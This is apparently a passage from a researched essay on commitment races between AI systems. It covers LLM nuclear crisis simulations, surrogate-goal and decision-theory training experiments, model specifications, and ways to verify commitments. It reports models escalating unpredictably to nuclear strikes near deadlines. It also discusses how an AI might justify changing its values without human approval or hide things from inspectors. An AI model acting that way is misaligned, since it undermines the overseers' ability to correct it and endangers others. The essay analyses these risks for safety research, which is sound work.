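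The models often considered commitment and reputation. Claude reasoned explicitly about commitment in 85 per cent of games. When the stakes were low, its actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, but once a crisis approached nuclear use, it usually did more than it had announced. Gemini followed its announcements only about half the time and described its unpredictability as a tool.

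GPT-5.2's behaviour shows that a good record can be misleading. In games without a deadline, it was restrained, and its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. Under a deadline, the highest level of escalation it typically reached rose from nuclear posturing to threatening all-out nuclear strikes. In one game against Gemini, it was restrained for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear campaign on the last one, which an accident turned into all-out war. Gemini had just cited GPT-5.2's habit of not carrying out its threats and expected a conventional attack. This fits DiGiovanni's warning about past behaviour, since Gemini couldn't tell from GPT-5.2's record what it would do when the game was about to end. Payne accepts that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

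Payne also concludes that high mutual credibility sped up conflict, but the evidence is three games between copies of the same model, and they don't show this. Two Claudes with high credibility used nuclear weapons by turn 4 and finished by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 with equally high credibility didn't use them until turn 6 and played for 40 turns. Two Geminis with low credibility used them on turn 1. The conclusion would matter a great deal for AIs that can prove their commitments, but "credible" here means having a record of matching words with deeds, which is much weaker than letting the other side read an unbreakable commitment in one's code.

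Some of these differences between models may last. Payne describes an earlier tournament of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas that he ran with Alloui-Cros, in which an older Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when it badly hurt their results. By October 2026, newer models had replaced the three in the nuclear simulation, so its exact percentages are weak evidence about current models.

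### Can a model treat a harmless threat as a real one?

Models that resist threats so strongly would benefit from surrogate goals, because carrying out a threat would then do no harm. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that prompts and training can make a model respond to threats to burn money roughly as it does to ordinary threats. They also found that much can go wrong in the process.

The researchers sampled each model's response to each threat 20 times to estimate how often it gave in. In early trials, some models never gave in, which would have made the test trivial. Others gave in to pointless threats, such as spending money on pineapple pizzas, as often as to threats that would hurt the user. The researchers therefore wrote longer prompts to make the responses more varied and to discourage giving in to pointless threats. As a result, the default behaviour that the surrogate goal had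 to reproduce was partly a product of the prompt.

The three models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, also had different problems with the methods. GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite a money-burning threat as an ordinary one, which left usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. With the simple prompt, Claude 3 Opus, but not GPT-4, did much worse on tests of general ability, apparently because it refused more questions. Some models took "burning money" to mean wasting it until the researchers changed the wording.

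To check for side effects, the researchers wrote 1,216 situations without threats in which the agent could stop money from burning. The method with three separate prompts changed the models' behaviour by about 1 to 5 per cent, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed it by about 9 per cent. The simple prompt changed it by slightly more than 5 per cent in models that could reason before answering and by over 10 per cent in models that couldn't. The researchers thought a change of over 10 per cent would usually be unacceptable.

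The scenarios allowed only giving in or refusing. A real business might answer a negative advertising campaign with a positive one of its own, but it is unclear what the matching response to burning money would be. An ordinary threat might also involve a third party that the surrogate threat would not. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest a more direct test, measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat. Because the threatener would choose its own threats, this test could also show whether threateners switch to the surrogate.

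### Do models treat a copy's choice as linked to their own?

Alice's reason for demanding 50 from a twin depends on her decision theory. Under evidential decision theory, one of the acausal theories, she can consider what her choice indicates about the twin's, whereas under causal decision theory she can consider only what her choice causes.

Newcomb's problem is the standard way to tell the two theories apart. A reliable predictor has put a large sum in a closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. You may also take a second box, which contains a small sum. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the prediction is already made. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because people who do so usually find the large sum. The forum post *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder* reports that all the major models took one box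 in an informal test of models from early 2026. It adds that a December 2024 paper by Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and others found that more capable models make this choice more often.

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* shows that training can push a model the other way. The researchers trained Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 on games against a copy of itself. Each copy got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 and the cooperator lost 1. The training scored each of 16 attempts at the same prompt by its average points against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

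Suppose 8 of the 16 attempts cooperate. Each cooperator meets 7 other cooperators and 8 defectors, so it averages (7 × 1 − 8 × 1) / 15, or about −0.07. Each defector meets 8 cooperators and 7 other defectors, so it averages (8 × 2) / 15, or about 1.07. The training therefore reinforces defection, even though each attempt would get 1 if all cooperated and 0 if all defected. Because the training rewards each attempt relative to the others, it doesn't account for the link between copies that makes cooperation attractive.

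After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct. Before training, it never agreed that cooperating with a copy was irrational, but afterwards it agreed in 18 of 20 samples. The change also reached abstract questions that weren't part of the training. On 130 questions from a test of decision-theoretic attitudes that Oesterheld and others published in 2024, Kimi switched from the evidential answer to the causal one on 24 and the other way on 2.

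Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each preferred functional decision theory in all 100 samples. An agent following that theory chooses as if it were deciding for every copy of its decision procedure, so the theory also supports cooperating with a copy. These answers are somewhat encouraging for bargains between copies, though a model can favour a theory in discussion without following it in a negotiation. They matter less for bargains between different AIs, whose choices may not be linked in this way.

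The researchers designed the Kimi experiment to produce the effect with few resources. They think developers are very unlikely to train on such a pure version of the problem, and that the effect may be weaker in more varied training or easy to reverse. But developers may train models on far more multi-agent games than this experiment did, and nobody has a good estimate of how large the effect would be in that case.

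### Do models look for alternatives before they commit?

None of these experiments lets a model bind itself irreversibly, which is what makes a commitment race dangerous. In Payne's crises, a model could threaten an attack on one turn and hold back on the next. In Ashery and colleagues' populations, the committed agents never changed their behaviour, but the experimenters had fixed it in advance.

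The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test how models handle such a choice. One test would check whether models recommend or make commitments incompatible with a later safe Pareto improvement (SPI), including when a user asks for such commitments. Another would give a model a high-stakes decision, enough time and suitable tools, and check whether it looks for SPI-like alternatives before it commits. The Center also wants to find out whether models recognise SPIs, reason correctly about other parties' incentives, and can identify which questions experts still dispute.

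These tests would start with ordinary conversations, then move on to negotiations between models that delegate to other agents, and then to richer settings such as Project Kahn. The Center's April 2026 agenda points to one preliminary example but otherwise describes plans, so it doesn't show how often models endorse rash commitments. The Center's researchers have the informal impression that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even when given a lot of background material, though useful for some tasks.

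The Center's example of a race would suit a stricter test. In it, two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource, and neither can check what the other has done until later. An experimenter could vary the delay and what the models are told about how often others give way, and could offer a renegotiation program as an alternative. If a model still locked in 60 per cent when the alternative was clearly better, developers would have a specific failure to try to correct.

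A good result would be harder to interpret. The Center expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, so a short test could easily miss them. It is also unsure how well evidence from current models will transfer to later ones. A model that chooses carefully in a game with imaginary stakes may behave differently when its commitment is binding. It may also behave differently when it has a deadline, as GPT-5.2 did.

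## What could developers settle in advance, and what could go wrong?

Developers shape how an AI bargains by choosing its training, its written rules and the ways it can bind itself, mostly before anyone knows what it will bargain over. Torges thinks this makes developers better placed to prevent a clash than the AIs will be later, largely because developers know much less than the AIs will.

### Why it helps not to know

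In the data centre example, Nash's rule gave Alice 100 points and Bob 50, while Kalai and Smorodinsky's gave each about 66.7. Suppose two developers choose a rule years earlier, when each thinks its AI is as likely to end up in Alice's position as in Bob's. If a point is worth the same to them in either position, both prefer Nash's rule, because it gives each of them 75 points on average and the other rule gives about 66.7. If they choose different rules, their AIs clash half the time, and the developer that chose Nash's rule averages 25 points while the other averages about 33. Even a developer that disliked Nash's rule on principle would lose far more from a mismatch than from accepting it.

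The agreement lasts only while it is unclear which position each AI will end up in. Once a developer thinks its AI is more than two-thirds likely to end up in Bob's position, the developer prefers Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, and the original disagreement returns.

Torges adds that human negotiators tend to fear a catastrophe more than they want an extra gain. They also often don't know all the possible deals, so they look for one that both sides can accept instead of holding out for the best. They may gain less than they could have, but they are less likely to reach a stalemate.

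None of this guarantees an agreement. In a close race, each developer may settle its training methods before it sees what the other has chosen. Developers that release one model after another may also put up with some failed bargains early on, hoping that the rival will switch to their preferred standard in its next version. Once they do share a standard, though, neither gains by leaving it, because a mismatch hurts both. They would need much less policing than the parties to an arms treaty. (Competition law may limit what rival companies can agree on, a question that Torges leaves open.)

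Developers could avoid the problem by building one AI together. Torges thinks this would be better if they managed it, but he knows of no case in which organisations merged just to solve a coordination problem. Organisations usually write technical standards and stay separate.

### Bargaining norms in a published specification

The partial commitments that DiGiovanni describes include norms of symmetry, which a developer can write into its model specification on its own. Under such a norm, Alice would ask for no more than she would grant Bob if they changed places. An auditor could test this by giving the AI the same dispute twice, once on each side, and checking whether it proposes the same division. But both Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's would pass, so two AIs could pass the test and still make incompatible demands.

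Anthropic and OpenAI already publish documents of this kind. Anthropic's document, *Claude’s Constitution*, asks Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation, without representing that party's interests. Claude should be courteous to other AI agents that are courteous in return, and may treat hostile ones with suspicion. It should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone, though it may keep its opinions to itself.

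A Claude that lived up to this standard of honesty couldn't bluff by announcing that it would take 70 or nothing when it was willing to take 30. But honesty alone doesn't rule out a threat that an AI means to carry out, and a reputation for honesty would make such a threat more credible. Other norms have to prevent such threats. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even on request, and this would count against locking in a demand when the alternative is war.

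Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to fixed rules, but one exception is when the lack of a firm commitment would give others an incentive to manipulate the AI. This is close to Kokotajlo's reason for wanting AIs to resist bullies. This reasoning could justify a firm rule against giving in to threats, but two AIs with such a rule could clash if they defined threats differently.

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) puts more weight on instructions. Under it, models should obey users and developers except in particular categories that call for refusal or a safer answer, and they should limit side effects and express uncertainty. Neither honesty nor obedience determines whether an AI should demand 50 or 70, so how hard such an AI bargains would depend largely on who instructs it. Two customers could send copies of the same model into a bargain with incompatible demands.

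If one developer wrote a good clause about bargaining, others could easily adopt it. Anthropic lets anyone reuse its constitution for any purpose without asking permission, and OpenAI has released its specification into the public domain (OpenAI, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025).

Checking whether an AI follows the text is harder. Anthropic admits that its training is imperfect and that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution. It wrote the document for its general-access models, says that some specialised models don't fully fit it, and expects to revise it in important ways. A rival would therefore want to know which document covers the model that will bargain, even if the company uses that model only internally. It would also want some assurance that the company won't change the rules just before the talks. Anthropic notes that firm rules make a model's behaviour more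 predictable and easier to test, but can work badly in situations nobody foresaw.

If only Alice's developer adopts a symmetry norm, the result depends on what she does when Bob refuses to follow it. If she gives way, everyone can learn from the published text that they can safely demand more. If she insists, she may deter AIs that read the text before they commit, but she clashes with those that committed without reading it.

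### Training many AIs on one solution

Several developers could go further and train their AIs on the same bargaining solution until others come to expect it. Someone in an online discussion suggested that perhaps a third of AIs, or just the most prominent projects, could establish a solution as the focal point. With Alice's payoffs, a third would be enough to stop her from demanding 70, because the threshold is two in seven, as it was for the norm against racing.

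It might not be enough to make her demand 50, though, because she does better by settling for 30 if too many of the others insist on 70. Where the parties' positions differ, developers have to choose a formal rule instead of an even split.

Developers can't write such a rule directly into a neural network, because its bargaining habits are spread through what it has learned. Torges therefore suggests that they coordinate on training. They could use similar rewards and practice partners, or give human raters the same instructions for judging how an AI bargains. They could also agree on a procedure for settling high-stakes disputes. A common standard might also arise without agreement if a company sold a bargaining module so good that every developer used it.

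To verify the results, developers could have their AIs bargain with each other in joint tournaments before release. A regulator could also require them to test each new system against existing ones in a sealed environment. Torges warns that testing against existing systems would make later developers adapt to the first one, which could give all of them a reason to deploy sooner. The developers would then be in a commitment race themselves.

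A single developer that trains its AIs on one solution mainly helps them deal with each other. If it has a large share of the market, it may also shift what everyone else expects. But moving early is risky, because the developer may have to retrain its models if its rivals agree on a different solution.

Good training material is a less ambitious option. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that companies include high-quality writing on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) in their training data. Outsiders can write it, and one developer can use it without waiting for others. Its AI might then recognise an otherwise missed chance to avoid a clash. Rivals would find it hard to judge the effect without questioning and testing the model. The benefit may also be small, because current models seem to reason poorly about SPIs. The material has to be ready before developers finish collecting data for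 the models that will do the important bargaining.

### Why surrogate goals may have to come first

Developers also don't need to agree with each other to use surrogate goals, which give threats a harmless target. A developer could fine-tune its AI to have such a goal, then let outsiders compare how the AI responds to threats against that target and to ordinary threats. The AI can benefit even if other developers do nothing similar, as long as threateners believe the goal is real.

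The Center on Long-Term Risk says surrogate goals arguably work only if an AI adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment, because an AI that sets its demands first may be reckless.

This creates a conflict between the developers' options. A rule such as "insist on an equal share" is itself a bargaining commitment. Suppose a developer writes it into a specification now and plans to add the surrogate goal in the next model. Other parties may suspect that the developer chose a tougher rule because it expected a clash to be less harmful, and refuse to accept the surrogate goal. The developer could avoid this by adopting the surrogate goal first, or by leaving the demands to a successor that already has it. The Center hasn't yet worked out exactly which decisions developers would have to leave to such a successor.

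The order would matter even more if real AIs could verify a surrogate goal but not the hypothetical behaviour that renegotiation programs depend on. Developers who set demands too early might then have given up surrogate goals, the most practical remedy.

### How a ban on changing values can lock out a remedy

In the Center's main example of a lock-out, developers worry that an AI might drift from the values they gave it, so they take the sensible precaution of strictly forbidding it to change them without human approval. The rule also covers surrogate goals, since adopting one is a change of values. This does little harm while the AI can ask someone, but if a war between AIs has killed everyone who could approve, the AI can't adopt a surrogate goal to protect whatever is left.

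Anthropic wants Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct its values, even when Claude is confident in its own reasoning. Its reason is that training can go wrong and leave an AI with harmful values that people need to be able to find and fix. Claude would presumably go against this if it gave itself a surrogate goal without asking.

The Center proposes an exception for cases where the AI is adopting a surrogate goal and can't possibly check with humans. It thinks this would add very little risk of the AI ending up with bad values. That may be too optimistic, because an AI that wanted to change its values for other reasons would have an incentive to conclude that it couldn't reach anyone and that its new goal was only a surrogate.

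Developers can avoid relying on that judgment in an emergency by approving a surrogate goal in advance and training the AI to have it. Or they could train the AI to respond to surrogate threats as it would to ordinary ones, without changing its other preferences, and state clearly that the ban doesn't cover this policy. Both options leave people in control of the change, but somebody has to think of them before the ban takes effect.

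A developer can also prevent an SPI without forbidding it, for example by training Alice to demand more from AIs that accept a safety net. The Center wants to collect cases of both kinds and turn them into a short checklist for AIs and the people who supervise them. It doubts a checklist would help much if the race to commit is itself the source of most of the danger.

### How others could check a commitment

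Most of these measures influence other parties only if those parties can find out what an AI will do. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggested in 2020 that advanced AIs were more likely to be large, messy neural networks, as hard to read as a brain, than the AIs earlier writers had often imagined, which could read each other's code. Independently built AIs might even be worse than people at judging each other's honesty, because people share an evolutionary history.

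The 2020 survey discussed several ways around this. AIs could redesign themselves to be easier to understand, though an AI might first hide something in its surroundings. They could rely on a chain of trust, in which Alice trusts a third AI that shares some of her components, and that AI trusts Bob because of their long history. They could also delegate bargaining to an agent openly trained for it. Reputation would help less as the stakes rose, since an AI might keep its word for years and then break it when it could eliminate its rivals.

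Simple automatic devices are easier to verify than more elaborate methods. The Soviet Union reportedly built a system that could launch a nuclear retaliation with very little human involvement. Such a device suits a threat much better than a complicated trade, and it can go off by mistake. More elaborate methods tend to favour cooperation, because they need the other side's help. A kidnapper can't easily hire a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract to kill the hostages, and their families have little reason to help him prove he means it. If crude devices become available long before good verification, AIs may be able to commit to threats before they can commit to a fallback, so developers have some reason to start work on verification early.

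AI laboratories could jointly build an arbitrator that examines each AI and certifies its commitments. The survey describes a hypothetical system with far more computing power than any of the parties and no other goals. It could refuse to certify threats, but it wouldn't punish anyone. Building it jointly would make it hard for any developer to bias it in secret, whereas a developer that built one alone would have trouble persuading rivals to trust it. It is unclear how much more capable than the parties the arbitrator would have to be, and running it might cost more than the resulting deals are worth.

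A simpler version is a trusted register that records who committed to what, and when. Its operator would still have a lot of power. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, describe this problem on blockchains (public ledgers like Ethereum). Operators who see a trade before it becomes final can insert their own trade ahead of it. They could also take bribes to report false information about the parties, and there might be no single participant who could prove it.

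Suppose Alice submits a demand for 70 and the operator shows it to Bob before publishing it. If Bob gets his own demand for 70 published first and Alice adapts, he ends up with 70 instead of 30. He could therefore bribe the operator with up to 40 units and be no worse off than if Alice had been first.

A register's operators can rely on penalties for cheating or on cryptographic proofs that make cheating impossible. According to Sun and colleagues, most systems in 2023 relied on monitoring and penalties, which work poorly when one successful fraud brings in an enormous amount. A single bargain over most of the world's computing power would be an extreme case. Cryptographic proofs could handle neural networks about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but running the network with a proof took 10 to 20 times as long. Sun and colleagues saw plenty of room for improvement, so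 proofs may now be faster and handle larger networks.

Even a perfect proof that Bob runs a particular network doesn't show what that network will do in a crisis. One reader of the 2020 survey suggested that AIs could run copies of each other in invented situations and watch how they behave. This might show what Bob would have demanded if Alice had refused to renegotiate, which is information her program needs. It would work only if Bob were willing to hand over a copy and the copy couldn't tell a test from a real situation.

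Since 2020, language models have also made a more modest approach possible, in which an AI gives another agent written instructions that outsiders can read. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions agents bound to auditable instructions as one way to commit credibly. DiGiovanni's 2026 examples include software that keeps an AI's ordinary demands separate from its rules for renegotiating. An auditor could then check the renegotiation rules without understanding everything that led to the demand. But the auditor would still have to trust that the model follows its instructions and that nobody can replace those instructions.

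### Well-meant measures that make things worse

The most obvious precaution is to train an AI to insist on a fair share. Suppose one such AI, Alice, always demands 50. Three in ten of the AIs she meets demand 70, and the rest demand 50 or less. She gets 35 units on average, and 30 per cent of her bargains collapse. Suppose also that half of the AIs that demand 70 would accept a fallback of 30 each after a clash. If Alice can accept it too, and nobody changes their demands, her average rises to 39.5 and only 15 per cent collapse.

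A second precaution could take that fallback away. If her developer forbids her to make new commitments until people have reviewed them, she still insists on 50 but can't commit to the fallback. The Center on Long-Term Risk worries that its own efforts to prevent hasty commitments might also delay the ones that make an SPI possible. Delay could do lasting harm if AIs find it harder to agree on an SPI after one of them has moved. A developer could reduce this risk by restricting demands and threats while letting the AI prepare fallbacks, as long as the fallbacks don't lead it to demand more.

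A developer could instead avoid conflict by making its AI accept almost anything. Suppose Alice commits to accept any offer above 20, and her developer publishes the rule. Bob offers her 21 and keeps 79. If the developer had known about Yudkowsky's policy of sometimes refusing unfair offers, Alice could have used it and been in a stronger position. An AI that accepted every offer would avoid clashes, but Torges doubts that developers would want to build one. Such an AI would also make it more tempting to demand a lot from everyone else.

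### Could people leave this to later AIs?

Later AIs will know who they are bargaining with and what is at stake, and they may understand bargaining far better than anyone does now. A superintelligence would have every incentive to find a good bargaining method itself, and people who choose one for it could easily choose badly.

The first AIs able to make dangerous commitments may be more advanced versions of current models rather than superintelligent systems. They may have picked up bargaining habits in training that nobody examined closely, and they could bind their successors to commitments before those successors can reconsider them.

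Developers could tell AIs to become wiser before doing anything irreversible, but this helps only if an AI has a reasonable idea of what becoming wiser means. People can check whether a program runs, but they have no comparable test for which starting beliefs are reasonable or which decision theory is correct. Views on these questions partly determine what counts as a mistake. An AI could obey people and do excellent work while holding views on these questions that those people would reject after careful thought, and it might pass those views on to the AIs it helps build.

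Suppose an AI promises to do whatever a wiser version of its early self would have wanted, and defines "wiser" as having better starting probabilities. It later concludes that probabilities are the wrong way to represent some kinds of uncertainty. If the promise is binding, the AI has to keep reasoning in a way it no longer accepts. Waiting until it is more intelligent wouldn't fix this, because the mistake is in how the promise defines "wiser".

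This is a good reason to avoid fixing answers that later AIs could work out for themselves, but not a reason to leave everything to them. Training material, better verification and carefully worded exceptions mostly keep options open. A shared bargaining solution rules some options out, so it needs a stronger justification. But developers may be able to agree on one only while they don't know whom it will favour, and if they wait until they know, they may lose that chance.

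At a minimum, developers could instruct AIs to be cautious when they face a difficult question about commitments and think they have to decide without consulting anyone. If there is time to consult people, those people will need to understand the question.
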